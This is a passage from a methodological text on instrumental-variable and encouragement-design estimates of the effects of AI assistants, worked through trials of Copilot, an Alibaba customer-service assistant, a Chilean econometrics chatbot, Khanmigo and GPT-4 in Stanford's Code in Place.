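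The bias normally affects the size of an estimate, not its direction. Tudball, Bowden and colleagues (2021) show this in *Mendelian randomisation with coarsened exposures* for studies that use genes as instruments and record a continuous trait, such as liability to a disease, as a yes-or-no diagnosis. In their model, the estimate keeps the right sign. They expect it to be typically more inflated when the diagnosis is rarer, much as the Copilot estimate grows much larger when only the 1.6% who used it every week count as users.

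### When "ever used" is a sound definition

*On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) gives a condition under which researchers can safely count any use at all as treatment. The encouragement can move people from no use to some use, but not from some use to more. This always holds when people in the control group can't get the assistant. Under this condition, the ratio is the average effect of whatever amount of use each complier took up. In the Copilot trial, 1.4 hours is roughly that average, and it includes both people who tried Copilot once and people who used it every week.

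Under the same condition, researchers can work out the average outcome under treatment for people who took up each amount. Rose and Shem-Tov do this for an experiment in Oregon that randomised access to Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Those who stayed on Medicaid longest used the most healthcare and reported the worst health. Researchers can't use this method to work out how these people would have fared without insurance, so they can't tell whether a longer spell on Medicaid had a larger effect.

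The condition will often fail for popular chatbots. Suppose a university offers free subscriptions to a chatbot that also has a free version. The offer gets 10% of students to start using the chatbot, and they gain 4 points each. Another 30% already used the free version, and they gain 1 point each because the offer leads them to use the chatbot more. The ITT is 0.10 × 4 + 0.30 × 1, or 0.7 points, and the first stage for any use is 0.10. Dividing the ITT by the first stage gives 7 points, although no group gained more than 4.

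### An average effect per unit of use

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by measuring the amount of use and dividing the ITT by the difference in its average. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, showed what the result means. Let use take the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on up to J, and assume that encouragement never lowers anyone's use. Then:

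ITT / (difference in average use) = w1·E1 + w2·E2 + … + wJ·EJ

Here Ej is the average effect of moving from level j − 1 to level j, among the people whom encouragement moves from below level j to level j or higher. The weight wj is pj / (p1 + p2 + … + pJ), where pj is the share of people whom encouragement moves in this way. Angrist and Imbens call this weighted average the average causal response. The effect can differ from step to step.

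If light use is level 1 and regular use is level 2, the Copilot licences move 90% of workers to level 1 or higher and 36% to level 2. Average use rises by 1.26 levels, so the average causal response is 1.29 / 1.26, or about 1.02 hours per level. The step from no use to light use gets a weight of 0.90 / 1.26, or 71%, and the step from light to regular use gets 29%. Regular users count towards both weights because they take both steps.

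The share of weeks in which a worker used Copilot is a finer measure of use. If control workers hardly used Copilot, the licences raised average use by about 41 percentage points. Assuming that savings rise in proportion to use, using Copilot every week instead of never would save 1.29 / 0.41, or 3.1 hours. That is less than the 3.56 hours that Dillon and colleagues report for using it in at least half the weeks. Even if control workers used Copilot in 5% of weeks, the saving would be only about 3.6 hours, so the published estimate looks more like the saving from using Copilot every week.

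The share of weeks in which someone used Copilot is still a fairly crude measure. It counts a week with one summarised email the same as a week with a hundred, and it ignores whether someone used Copilot early or late in the trial, even though weekly use fell from a peak of 55% to about 37%.

An average per unit can also hide opposite effects. Suppose light use of a tutor raises grades by 2 points, and going on to heavy use lowers them by 3. If encouragement moves 90% of students into at least light use and 60% into heavy use, the ITT is 0.90 × 2 − 0.60 × 3, or zero. The average causal response is then also zero, even though the tutor helped some students and harmed others. Marshall recommends relying on the ITT when effects may differ this much between levels, and reporting how many people the instrument moved past each level.

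### Counting chats at Alibaba

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, used a graded measure from the start. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. The agents answered customers of the shopping platform Taobao by text chat, mostly about refunds and deliveries, and often handled several chats at once. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The other 3,045 had only the usual support tools.

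Ni and colleagues measured use as the share of an agent's daily chats in which the agent sent one of the assistant's suggestions, edited or not. Among agents with the assistant, this share averaged 28.7% across days of work. About 18% of these agents never used it, and 6% used it in every chat. Access raised use by 25.4 percentage points after adjustment for differences between agents and between days. This first-stage effect was 22.8 points in the smaller sample of days with at least one customer rating.

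| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of raising use from none to all chats |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem (logarithm) | −0.082 | −0.323 |
| Length of chat (logarithm) | −0.011 | −0.042 |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of rated chats with one or two stars | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| Share of customers returning with the same problem within three days | 0.000 | 0.000 |

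All the effects except the last are significant at the 5% level. Dividing −0.082 by 0.254 gives −0.323, and dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184. Ni and colleagues describe the first result as a 32.3% reduction in the time needed to identify the problem, but a change of −0.323 in log time is a fall of about 28%. If they had counted anyone who ever sent a suggestion as a user, the first stage would have been about 0.82 and the effect about −0.10.

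Few agents went from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them, so the right-hand column is largely an extrapolation. Every agent started from zero, and one who reached 80% also passed 10%, so low levels of use get the most weight in the average. But a straight-line extrapolation is more reasonable here than in the Copilot trial. If the assistant speeds up only the chats in which an agent uses it, doubling the share of those chats doubles the time saved.

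The line would curve if agents used the assistant only in the chats where it helped most. There is some sign of this, as agents with the highest ratings before the experiment took up 19.7% of suggestions when the diagnosis matched the problem recorded at the end of the chat and 15.5% when it didn't. The gap is small, so agents were not especially good at picking out the useful suggestions.

This definition also counts an agent as not having used the assistant if she reads a diagnosis and then types her own reply, even if the assistant saved her time. Ni and colleagues checked for such effects among agents who had the assistant but never sent a suggestion, and found no significant change in any of the main outcomes. That is reassuring, although agents who never send suggestions may not read them either.

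The results by skill show how far the estimates can extrapolate beyond observed use. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 in the top fifth, while the estimated effects of use were +2.14 and −1.51. Agents in the bottom fifth had averaged 2.18, so the estimate implies that using the assistant in every chat would raise their average to 4.3, above the top fifth's starting average of 4.01. They actually used it in 39% of chats, and their average rose to 2.98.

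Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted the routines of the best agents, who spent longer away from each chat while using it. Part of the pattern may instead be regression to the mean. Some agents were in the bottom fifth because of a run of harsh customers, and their ratings would have recovered anyway, while lucky agents in the top fifth would have slipped back. The regressions adjust for each agent and each day, but apparently not for the change that each fifth would have shown without the assistant. The ratings of bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, almost exactly the estimated effect of access, so the estimate makes almost no allowance for the recovery we would expect from luck alone.

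### When people misreport their use

Alibaba and Microsoft could record use directly. Many other researchers have to ask participants, some of whom answer wrongly because they forget, misunderstand the question or don't want to admit to using AI. Random errors of this kind make the effect of use look larger in an encouragement design, although they usually make it look smaller in an ordinary regression.

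At the university in the previous section, an email raises use from 40% to 60% and the average score by 1 point, so the complier effect is 5 points. Suppose 15% of users deny using the assistant and 10% of non-users claim to use it. Reported use is then 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 10%, or 55%, among students who got the email, and 0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 10%, or 40%, among those who didn't. The first stage appears to be 15 percentage points instead of 20, and the estimated effect rises to 6.7 points.

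Tommasi and Zhang (2022), in *Identifying Program Benefits When Participation Is Misreported*, give the general result:

estimate = true complier effect / (1 − false negatives − false positives)

Both error rates are rates among compliers. In the example, the denominator is 1 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 0.75. Misreporting on this scale isn't unusual. Tommasi and Zhang reviewed economics articles published since 1996 and found a median misclassification rate of 27% in studies of the benefits of programmes.

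The formula assumes that encouragement doesn't change how people report their use. That assumption may fail when an employer hands out licences and then asks who has used them. If 25% of non-users who got the university's email claimed to use the assistant, perhaps to please whoever sent it, while the other error rates stayed the same, reported use in that group would be 61%. The apparent first stage would be 21 points and the estimate would be 4.8, which is close to the truth only because two errors cancel. If the email instead made students worry about accusations of cheating, more users would deny using the assistant and the estimate would be too large.

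When researchers have more than one source of information about use, they can reduce the bias by separating clear cases from doubtful ones. Tommasi and Zhang describe a method with one indicator for almost certain users and another for almost certain non-users. People whose use is doubtful belong to neither group. Researchers use the first indicator to estimate the compliers' average outcome with the treatment and the second to estimate their average without it, with the same kind of subtraction that recovered the compliers' scores of 60 and 55 in the university example. The method still requires that errors be unrelated to outcomes among people with the same true use, so it would fail if struggling students were more likely to hide their use.

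### Logs, surveys and browser records

A company's logs don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but they cover only its own product. Dillon and colleagues could see when someone opened Copilot but not when the same person opened ChatGPT. This gap is probably large by now. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 ChatGPT users who had shared their histories with researchers said they also used another AI service more than once a month. A log can therefore give an accurate first stage for one product but a poor one for AI use in general.

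Surveys can cover every chatbot and ask what people used it for, but people are poor at estimating how much they use something. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook and TikTok users overestimated their time on the platforms, and Facebook users underestimated their number of visits. Such errors affect measures of how much people used an assistant differently from measures of whether they used one. If everyone reports 50% more minutes than they spend, the difference in average minutes is also 50% too large, and the estimated effect per minute is a third too small. If everyone adds the same ten minutes, the error cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

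Browser extensions can record use without the chatbot company's cooperation, but they narrow the sample. *Safety Nudges* (2026) required participants to have a personal computer on which they could install a Chrome extension. It also asked them to choose either ChatGPT or Claude and use no other chatbot for study-related purposes during the two-week study. An extension on a computer doesn't record phone use, and asking participants to use only one chatbot makes their use easier to measure but changes the behaviour being studied.

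Researchers can combine self-reports with usage logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a survey that researchers linked to the respondents' usage records, partly because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do. In an encouragement design, researchers could use logs from just a random subset of participants to estimate the rates of false reports and correct the first stage. They would need logs from both the encouraged and the unencouraged group, because error rates may differ between the groups.

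## Encouragement that moves few people

If encouragement hardly changes how much people use an AI assistant, researchers learn little about the effects of that use, however well they measure use. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports an experiment at a Chilean university where this problem arose even though the message was clear, the assistant was free and an exam was two days away.

### Three emails before a midterm

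The experiment took place in the second semester of 2025 at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, in seven sections of an undergraduate econometrics course. Students must pass the course to enter the master's stage of their degree, and many consider it one of the hardest in the programme. Gallegos built an assistant called GPT-UAI inside ChatGPT, using ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions. Anyone with the link could use it for free, and it did not track who used it.

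The course coordinators sent three emails to a random third of the students. The first introduced the assistant two days before the midterm, the second gave an example question to ask it, and the third, on the morning of the exam, linked to a video of less than a minute. University rules did not let Gallegos restrict access, so the other students could still find the assistant on the course website. Just before the exam, students reported on a short paper survey whether they knew of the assistant and had used it. The analysis covers 303 of the 384 students enrolled, including 101 from the emailed group.

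The emails raised awareness of the assistant by 21 percentage points, from 66%, and use by 11 points, from 51%. These first stages are small partly because 52% of the students who got no emails found the assistant on the course website themselves. Midterm grades were 0.05 standard deviations higher in the emailed group (standard error 0.12). With the emails as an instrument, the estimated effect on midterm grades is 0.25 standard deviations for knowing about the assistant (standard error 0.54) and 0.48 for using it at least once (standard error 1.04).

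Gallegos concludes that encouraging students to adopt the assistant did not improve their performance, but that later emails about how to use it did. The adoption experiment, however, was very unlikely to detect an improvement. Human tutoring, among the most effective interventions in education, raises achievement by roughly 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to research reviewed by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) in *One Click Away*. If GPT-UAI were as effective, getting 11% of students to use it would raise the group's average by 0.11 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is less than a third of the standard error.

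The problem was already in the plan that Gallegos registered in the AEA RCT Registry before the trial, *Teaching Econometrics with AI* (2025). It specified 385 students and a smallest detectable effect of about 0.3 standard deviations from sending the emails. If the emails raised use by 11 percentage points, using the assistant would have to raise grades by about 2.7 standard deviations to produce that effect, enough to lift an average student above 99% of the class. Gallegos acknowledges in a footnote that a larger sample might have detected a small effect.

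### How many people an experiment needs

Let p be the first stage and τ the average effect on compliers, so that the ITT is p × τ. With two groups of equal size, N people in total and an outcome whose standard deviation is σ, the standard error of the ITT is about 2σ/√N. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the ITT has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for N gives:

N = 4 × 2.8² × σ² / (p × τ)²

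The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the first stage, so halving the first stage quadruples it. The table shows the required sample size at different first stages for an assistant that raises compliers' grades by 0.3 standard deviations.

| First stage | Sample compared with full compliance | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 times | 350 |
| 66 points (ChatGPT in the Middlebury laboratory) | 2.3 times | 800 |
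| 50 points | 4 times | 1,400 |
| 21 points (awareness in Chile) | 22 times | 7,700 |
| 11 points (use in Chile) | 80 times | 27,800 |

Development economists call this the inverse-square rule. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* gives the example of a programme that only 10% of people take up, which needs 100 times the sample it would need with full take-up. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, warns that researchers often underestimate how much the first stage matters, and that optimism about it can leave them with far too small a sample.

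The rule assumes that τ stays the same when p changes. In the earlier example of an email and a $50 payment, the first stage is four times as large with the payment, but the ITT rises only from 0.6 to 0.9 points because the extra students who respond to the payment gain less. The university could therefore use a sample 2.25 times smaller, while the rule predicts one 16 times smaller.

Researchers can also reduce σ by controlling for something that predicts the outcome. Controlling for an earlier test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the final grade removes about half the variance, and so halves the required sample. Gallegos had administrative data such as gender, type of high school and progress through the degree, but apparently no earlier test scores. These controls hardly reduced the standard error, which was reported as 0.116 and would be 0.122 without any controls in groups of 101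 and 202 students.

### Dividing by an uncertain number

A small first stage also makes the estimate of the complier effect unreliable. The estimate is a ratio with the first stage as its denominator, and the usual methods work well only if researchers know the first stage fairly precisely. The standard measure of that precision is the first-stage F statistic. With a single instrument, F is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, then squared.

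In Chile, the emails clearly raised awareness of the assistant, by 21.3 points with a standard error of 4.7 (first-stage F of about 20). The estimated increase in use was 11.2 points with a standard error of 6.1 (F of only about 3.4). Its 95% interval runs from −1 to 23 points, so the emails may not have changed anybody's use. Gallegos's main instrumental-variable estimate uses awareness instead, which avoids most of the statistical difficulty. But this estimate is less interesting, because it measures the effect of knowing that the assistant exists, averaged over students who then used it and students who did not.

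Suppose the true first stage is 11 points and the ITT is 0.05 standard deviations, so the complier effect is 0.45. If chance lowers the measured first stage to 5 points, the estimate becomes 1.0. If chance raises it to 17 points, the estimate becomes 0.29. First-stage errors of the same size therefore move the estimate much further up than down, which skews its distribution. With a standard error of 6.1 points, the emails would appear to reduce use in about one sample in thirty, and the estimate would change sign.

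Weak instruments also bias estimates towards the comparison of users with non-users that researchers were trying to avoid. Random assignment balances groups only on average. By chance, the emailed group may contain a few more of the struggling students who would use an assistant anyway. That group will then have higher use and lower grades, and the ratio will make the assistant appear to lower grades. These chance differences matter little when the email changes many people's behaviour, but when it changes nobody's, they are the only reason that use differs between the groups. In that case, *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) shows that the median estimate is as biased as an ordinary regression on use.

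The same chance variation can make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. When the first stage is too large by chance, the standard error is too small, and this happens in the same samples where the estimate has moved closest to the biased comparison. The interval can then be narrow but centered on a wrong estimate.

### The Anderson-Rubin interval

Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published a method in 1949 that doesn't require dividing by the first stage. The researcher tests whether the data are compatible with each possible effect size and keeps the sizes that pass. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) gives the proof that in large samples the test keeps its stated error rate whether the instrument is weak or strong.

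In an invented experiment, emails raise use by 20 percentage points (standard error 8) and test scores by 2 points (standard error 0.8). The first-stage F-statistic is 6.25, and the estimated complier effect is 10 points. For simplicity, assume the sampling errors in the two differences are unrelated.

If the true effect were 5 points, a 20-percentage-point rise in use should raise the average score by 0.20 × 5, or 1 point. The actual rise was 2 points, which leaves a remainder of 1 point. The standard error of this remainder combines the uncertainty in both differences and equals √(0.8² + 5² × 0.08²), or 0.89. The remainder is therefore 1.12 standard errors from zero, less than the usual limit of 1.96, so 5 points belongs in the interval. The researcher repeats this test for other possible effects.

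| Possible effect | ITT it implies | Remainder | Standard error | Ratio | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 2.50 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.13 | 0 | Yes |
| 30 | 6 | −4 | 2.53 | −1.58 | Yes |
| 60 | 12 | −10 | 4.87 | −2.06 | No |

The Anderson-Rubin interval runs from 2 to 50 points, and the conventional interval from −1 to 21. The Anderson-Rubin interval extends so high because the true first stage may be much smaller than 20 points, in which case an average gain of 2 points would imply a very large effect on a few people. It excludes zero because testing for a zero effect is the same as testing whether the ITT is zero, and the ITT estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The conventional interval includes zero, which contradicts the ITT result.

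As the hypothesized effect grows, the ratio in the table approaches the first stage divided by its standard error, which is 2.5 here. If this limit is below 1.96 (equivalently, if F is below about 3.84), the test can't reject even extremely large effects and the interval is unbounded, as in the Chilean experiment. The last column below gives approximate intervals, calculated from Gallegos's published standard errors, in standard deviations of the midterm grade.

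| Treatment | F | Estimated effect | Conventional 95% interval | Anderson-Rubin 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the assistant | 20 | 0.25 | −0.8 to 1.3 | −1.0 to 1.4 |
| Using it one more time | 5.7 | 0.04 | −0.14 to 0.23 | −0.3 to 0.4 |
| Using it at least once | 3.4 | 0.48 | −1.6 to 2.5 | Every number |

The two methods give nearly the same result for awareness. For any use of the assistant, the data are compatible with every possible effect, good or bad. The conventional interval is narrower but still covers every plausible effect, so neither interval can help a student decide whether to use the assistant.

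### How large F has to be

Textbooks commonly advise researchers to trust conventional intervals once F exceeds 10. In *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020) showed that, with one instrument, this threshold doesn't guarantee that a 5% test will wrongly find an effect at most 5% of the time. With the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors from zero, that guarantee requires an F above 104.7. Researchers who keep the F threshold at 10 must instead require the estimate to be more than 3.43 standard errors from zero.

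Lee and colleagues applied these corrections to 57 papers in the *American Economic Review*, and at least half of the results that had seemed significant no longer were. They also proposed a less drastic procedure, tF, which adjusts the critical value smoothly according to F and left almost four-fifths of those results significant. *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV*, which Lee, McCrary and colleagues published in 2022, covered 61 papers. In that sample, tF increased standard errors by at least 49% for a quarter of the estimates.

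Angrist and Kolesár accept the calculations, but consider them too pessimistic for most research. The 104.7 threshold protects against the worst possible case, in which the sampling errors in the outcome and in use are perfectly correlated once the true effect has been subtracted. They call this correlation endogeneity, and in simple cases it is approximately:

(standard deviation of use / standard deviation of outcome) × (ordinary regression estimate − true effect)

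Conventional tests produce false positives at most 5% of the time if endogeneity is below 0.565 in absolute value, and less than 10% of the time if it is below 0.76, however weak the instrument. Angrist and Kolesár examine three well-known studies, on schooling, family size and class size, and endogeneity never exceeds 0.47 in any of them.

The formula gives a rough check for Chile. About half the students used the assistant, so the standard deviation of use is 0.5. For endogeneity to reach 0.565, the comparison of users with non-users would have to be wrong by 1.1 standard deviations of the midterm grade, and for it to reach 0.76, by 1.5. Education researchers regard effects of even half a standard deviation as rare. Selection could create a larger difference than that, but probably not one as large as 1.1, so Gallegos's conventional intervals, though very wide, are likely to be about as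 reliable as stated.

Angrist and Kolesár also warn against discarding results when F falls below a cut-off. An experiment with a weak instrument passes the cut-off only when chance has inflated its first stage, and estimates from those samples are the most biased. They recommend checking only that the first stage has the expected sign, which roughly halves the median bias and leaves the accuracy of the confidence intervals almost unchanged. A researcher whose emails appear to reduce use would then report only the ITT.

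Michael Keane and Timothy Neal would avoid conventional tests even with a first-stage F-statistic in the thousands, because those tests' false positives fall mostly on one side of the true value. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Data with Instrumental Variables* (2026) follows them in preferring the Anderson-Rubin test even when instruments appear strong. Angrist and Kolesár reply that a confidence interval is reliable if it contains the true value as often as it should, regardless of which side the errors fall on.

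For a randomised encouragement, I think the Anderson-Rubin interval is the better default, because it is not much longer than the conventional interval when the instrument is strong. At an F of 25 it is 9% to 18% longer, compared with 25% for the tF interval. At an F of 16 it is 15% to 32% longer, compared with 42% for tF. It also excludes zero exactly when the ITT is significant, and Angrist and Kolesár themselves find it hard to imagine a convincing case for a significant complier effect when the ITT is not significant.

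### Stronger encouragement

Sending more emails to the students in Chile would probably have achieved little, because 88% of those emailed already knew about the assistant and only about 62% had used it. A payment or a compulsory exercise might have got the rest to use it, though a strong incentive is also more likely to affect grades in other ways. Because half the control group used the assistant, no encouragement could have produced a first stage above 50 percentage points. Even at that maximum, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would have taken about 1,400 students by the earlier formula.

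Schools can go further than a university because they control what pupils do in class. Over two school years from 2024, Oreopoulos and Low ran a trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, struggling students in one or two randomly chosen grades out of three spent their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. Khanmigo gives hints and questions but not answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without a chatbot.

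Assignment raised practice on Khan Academy by 31 minutes a week, from almost nothing, and conversations with Khanmigo by 1.75 a week. Based on the reported standard errors, the first-stage F-statistic is above 120 for both, which exceeds even the threshold of 104.7. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records Oreopoulos and Low could match had messaged the tutor at least once.

But most students used the tutor very little. The median student sent it no message on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A large F shows that the encouragement measurably changed use, but the change may still be too small to teach anyone much.

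Maths scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers to emphasise 0.14, the implied effect of taking part in the sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low obtain this figure by scaling up the 0.08 to allow for students who had left the remedial programme. The scaling adds no new evidence, and the result is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

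Neither number measures the effect of AI tutoring. Dividing the effect by the number of conversations gives 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat. Oreopoulos and Low consider this implausible because assignment also added half an hour of practice. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations. Other researchers had estimated 0.005 to 0.009 per hour for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so practice alone could explain the whole gain.

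In January 2026, Khan Academy changed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to open by default shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it. The comparison was over time rather than randomised, but it suggests that students had already noticed the tutor and didn't want to talk to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but that most students don't. In a smaller experiment in the same district, he and his colleagues randomised whether students had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. Requiring use creates a much larger difference in tutoring than offering access does, but it means studying help that students did not choose. AI assistance improved accuracy on the next question, while the gains on a short test a week later were small and imprecise.

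### Choosing whom to encourage

Always-takers add noise to both groups. If Gallegos could have identified and excluded the half of the class who would have used GPT-UAI without the emails, the first stage among the rest would have been about 23 points. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would then take 6,800 students instead of 27,800, although researchers would have to screen about 13,800 to find them. The screening would have to happen before randomisation. Excluding users afterwards would remove compliers from the emailed group only, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

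A baseline survey would have solved only part of the problem in Chile, because some students presumably found the assistant later in the semester. Recruiting people who use no AI would be even harder, since by the final exam 95% of control students used a general chatbot to study.

Excluding never-takers helps in the same way. Coussens and Spiess (2021), in *Improving Inference from Simple Instruments through Compliance Estimation*, calculate the gain from knowing exactly who the compliers are. If compliers make up a share α of the sample, analysing them alone gives the same precision as increasing the full sample from N to N/α, provided that effects and noise are similar across people. With α at 11%, that is a ninefold increase. In Gallegos's experiment, analysing only compliers would leave just 34 students, and the standard error of the effect of use would still be about 0.35 standard deviations.

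Researchers can predict who is likely to be a complier, though they can't identify compliers exactly. Coussens and Spiess weight each person by the estimated effect of encouragement on use among people with similar characteristics. In a course where half the students are first-years, 18% of whom are compliers, and half are third-years, 4% of whom are, the overall first stage is 11 percentage points. Weighting multiplies precision by the average of the squared shares divided by the square of the average share. Here that is 0.0170 / 0.0121, or about 1.4, which is equivalent to having 40% more students.

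Weighting also changes whose effect the study estimates. First-years are 82% of compliers in this example, and weighting raises their share of the estimate to 95%. If the assistant raises first-years' scores by 2 points and third-years' by 10, the ordinary complier effect is 3.5 points and the weighted one is 2.4. Coussens and Spiess argue that this bias is often worth accepting because weighting usually reduces noise by more than it adds bias. Their argument is reasonable when effects are small compared with the noise and the characteristics that predict compliance are mostly unrelated to how much people benefit. It is less convincing for AI assistants if the students who are easiest to persuade are also the ones who need help most, or least.

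Chance patterns in a person's own behaviour can distort their weight, so Coussens and Spiess predict each person's compliance only from other people's data. Researchers who pick the subgroups with the largest first stage and analyse those tend to inflate the effects and overstate their statistical significance. Using dozens of combinations of the email and student characteristics as separate instruments is also risky. Angrist and Kolesár recall a study of schooling that turned quarter of birth into 180 instruments. When other researchers replaced the real birth quarters with random ones, they got similar estimates and standard errors.

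Small experiments would benefit most from weighting, but they also estimate the weights least precisely. In Chile, splitting the class in half would give a first-stage standard error of about 9 percentage points in each half, so Gallegos could not have distinguished a group with 18% compliers from one with 4%. When a course runs every semester, researchers can estimate compliance in one cohort and use the results to choose or weight students in the next.

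## When encouragement affects outcomes without changing use

An email that recommends an assistant two days before an exam also reminds students that the exam is coming. Some of them may revise for an extra hour and never open the assistant. The ITT includes any resulting gain in their grades, and dividing the ITT by the first stage attributes that gain to the assistant. The exclusion restriction rules this out by assuming that encouragement affects outcomes only by changing use.

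Researchers can sometimes find evidence that encouragement affected always-takers or never-takers, whose use it doesn't change. Among compliers, they can't separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of use, because compliers use the assistant only when encouraged. Medical researchers try to avoid this problem by blinding, which keeps patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, but Hirano and colleagues point out that blinding is typically impossible in an encouragement design.

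### How large the error can be

Suppose encouragement changes everyone's outcome by an average of g, apart from anything it does to use. This is its direct effect. If the first stage is p and the average effect of use on compliers is τ, then:

ITT = p·τ + g
estimate = ITT / p = τ + g / p

Suppose that using an assistant in a course raises compliers' grades by 4 points. The email encouraging students to use it also reminds them about the exam, and that reminder raises every recipient's grade by half a point.

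| First stage | ITT | Estimated effect of use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

Half a point would hardly matter to a student, but with a first stage of 0.1 it more than doubles the estimate. If the email had instead annoyed students and lowered each student's score by 0.4 points, the estimate would have been zero. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the biased estimate.

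Researchers sometimes count the direct effect of encouragement on compliers as part of the effect they want to estimate, so only direct effects on non-compliers cause an error. *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis* (2020), a paper on mobile health programmes, cites a result by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin for this case. The error is the average direct effect on non-compliers multiplied by the odds of being a non-complier, (1 − p) / p, where p is the first stage. Those odds are 9 when p is 0.1 and 0.25 when p is 0.8.

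*OpenCollab* (2026), a paper about software for teams of coding agents, rearranges the formula in an appendix to find the smallest first stage that researchers need. If the direct effect on non-compliers could be as large as D, and the researchers will tolerate an error of ε, the first stage must be at least D / (D + ε). With a possible direct effect of half a point and a tolerable error of one point, the encouragement has to change the behaviour of at least a third of the participants, which is far more than most emails achieve.

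### GPT-4 in a Stanford coding course

Code in Place is a free online programming course for beginners, run from Stanford University. In spring 2023, 8,762 students enrolled, and 5,831 of them completed the first week's work. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues study the effect of offering GPT-4 to some of these students. In the fourth week, the course emailed 3,581 of them, chosen at random, about a new chat tool and added a button for it to their course home page. The other 2,250 got neither the email nor the button. Nine days later, everyone could sit an optional, ungraded exam of five coding problems.

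Earlier experiments in the course had advertised new features in the same way, and each had raised engagement. This one lowered it.

| Group | Students | Sat the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Offered GPT-4 | 3,581 | 44.1% |
| – used it | 510 | 62.4% |
| – did not use it | 3,071 | 41.1% |
| Not offered GPT-4 | 2,250 | 48.4% |

The offer reduced exam participation by 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9). It also reduced homework completion in the sixth week by 4.6 points. The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer.

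Nie and colleagues present the fall in participation as an effect of the offer, and don't convert it into an effect of use. The conversion shows why that was wise. Only 14.2% of the offered group used the chat before the exam, so if the whole drop came from them, using GPT-4 made them 4.3 / 0.142, or about 30 points, less likely to sit it. Controls couldn't open the course's chat tool, so there were no always-takers and every user was a complier. If the offer had no effect on never-takers, 41.1% of them would also have sat the exam without it. The share of compliers who would have done so is then:

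(48.4 − 0.858 × 41.1) / 0.142 = 92.5%

It is hard to believe that 92.5% of any large group would have sat an ungraded exam that most of the course skipped. Among controls over 40, the age group most likely to sit it, 58% did. The students who used GPT-4 were only slightly more engaged beforehand. They attended an average of 1.75 of the first two classes, compared with 1.64 for those who ignored the offer. Given sampling error, the true rate could be as low as about 75%, but that is still far above any age group's rate.

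More likely, the offer discouraged students who never used the chat. The next table shows which combinations of effects would fit the observed averages.

| Users who would have sat the exam without GPT-4 | Implied effect of using it | Implied effect of the offer on non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | −30 points | 0 points |
| 75% | −13 points | −3 points |
| 62.4% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | +12 points | −7 points |

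A direct effect of 3 to 7 points seems plausible, since 78% of the offered students opened the email and only 15% clicked through to the chat. The experiment can't show which row is right. GPT-4 may even have kept its users in the course while the announcement drove other students away.

Results are even harder to attribute to use among students from countries that the United Nations ranks low on human development. The offer raised their exam participation from 27.5% to 42.3%, but only 14.4% of those who received it used the GPT-4 chat. Dividing the rise by the first stage gives an effect of 103 percentage points, which is impossible. About 16 more of the 111 offered students sat the exam than would have at the control group's rate, and 16 had used GPT-4. The subgroup had only 180 students, and the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, so chance may explain much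 of it.

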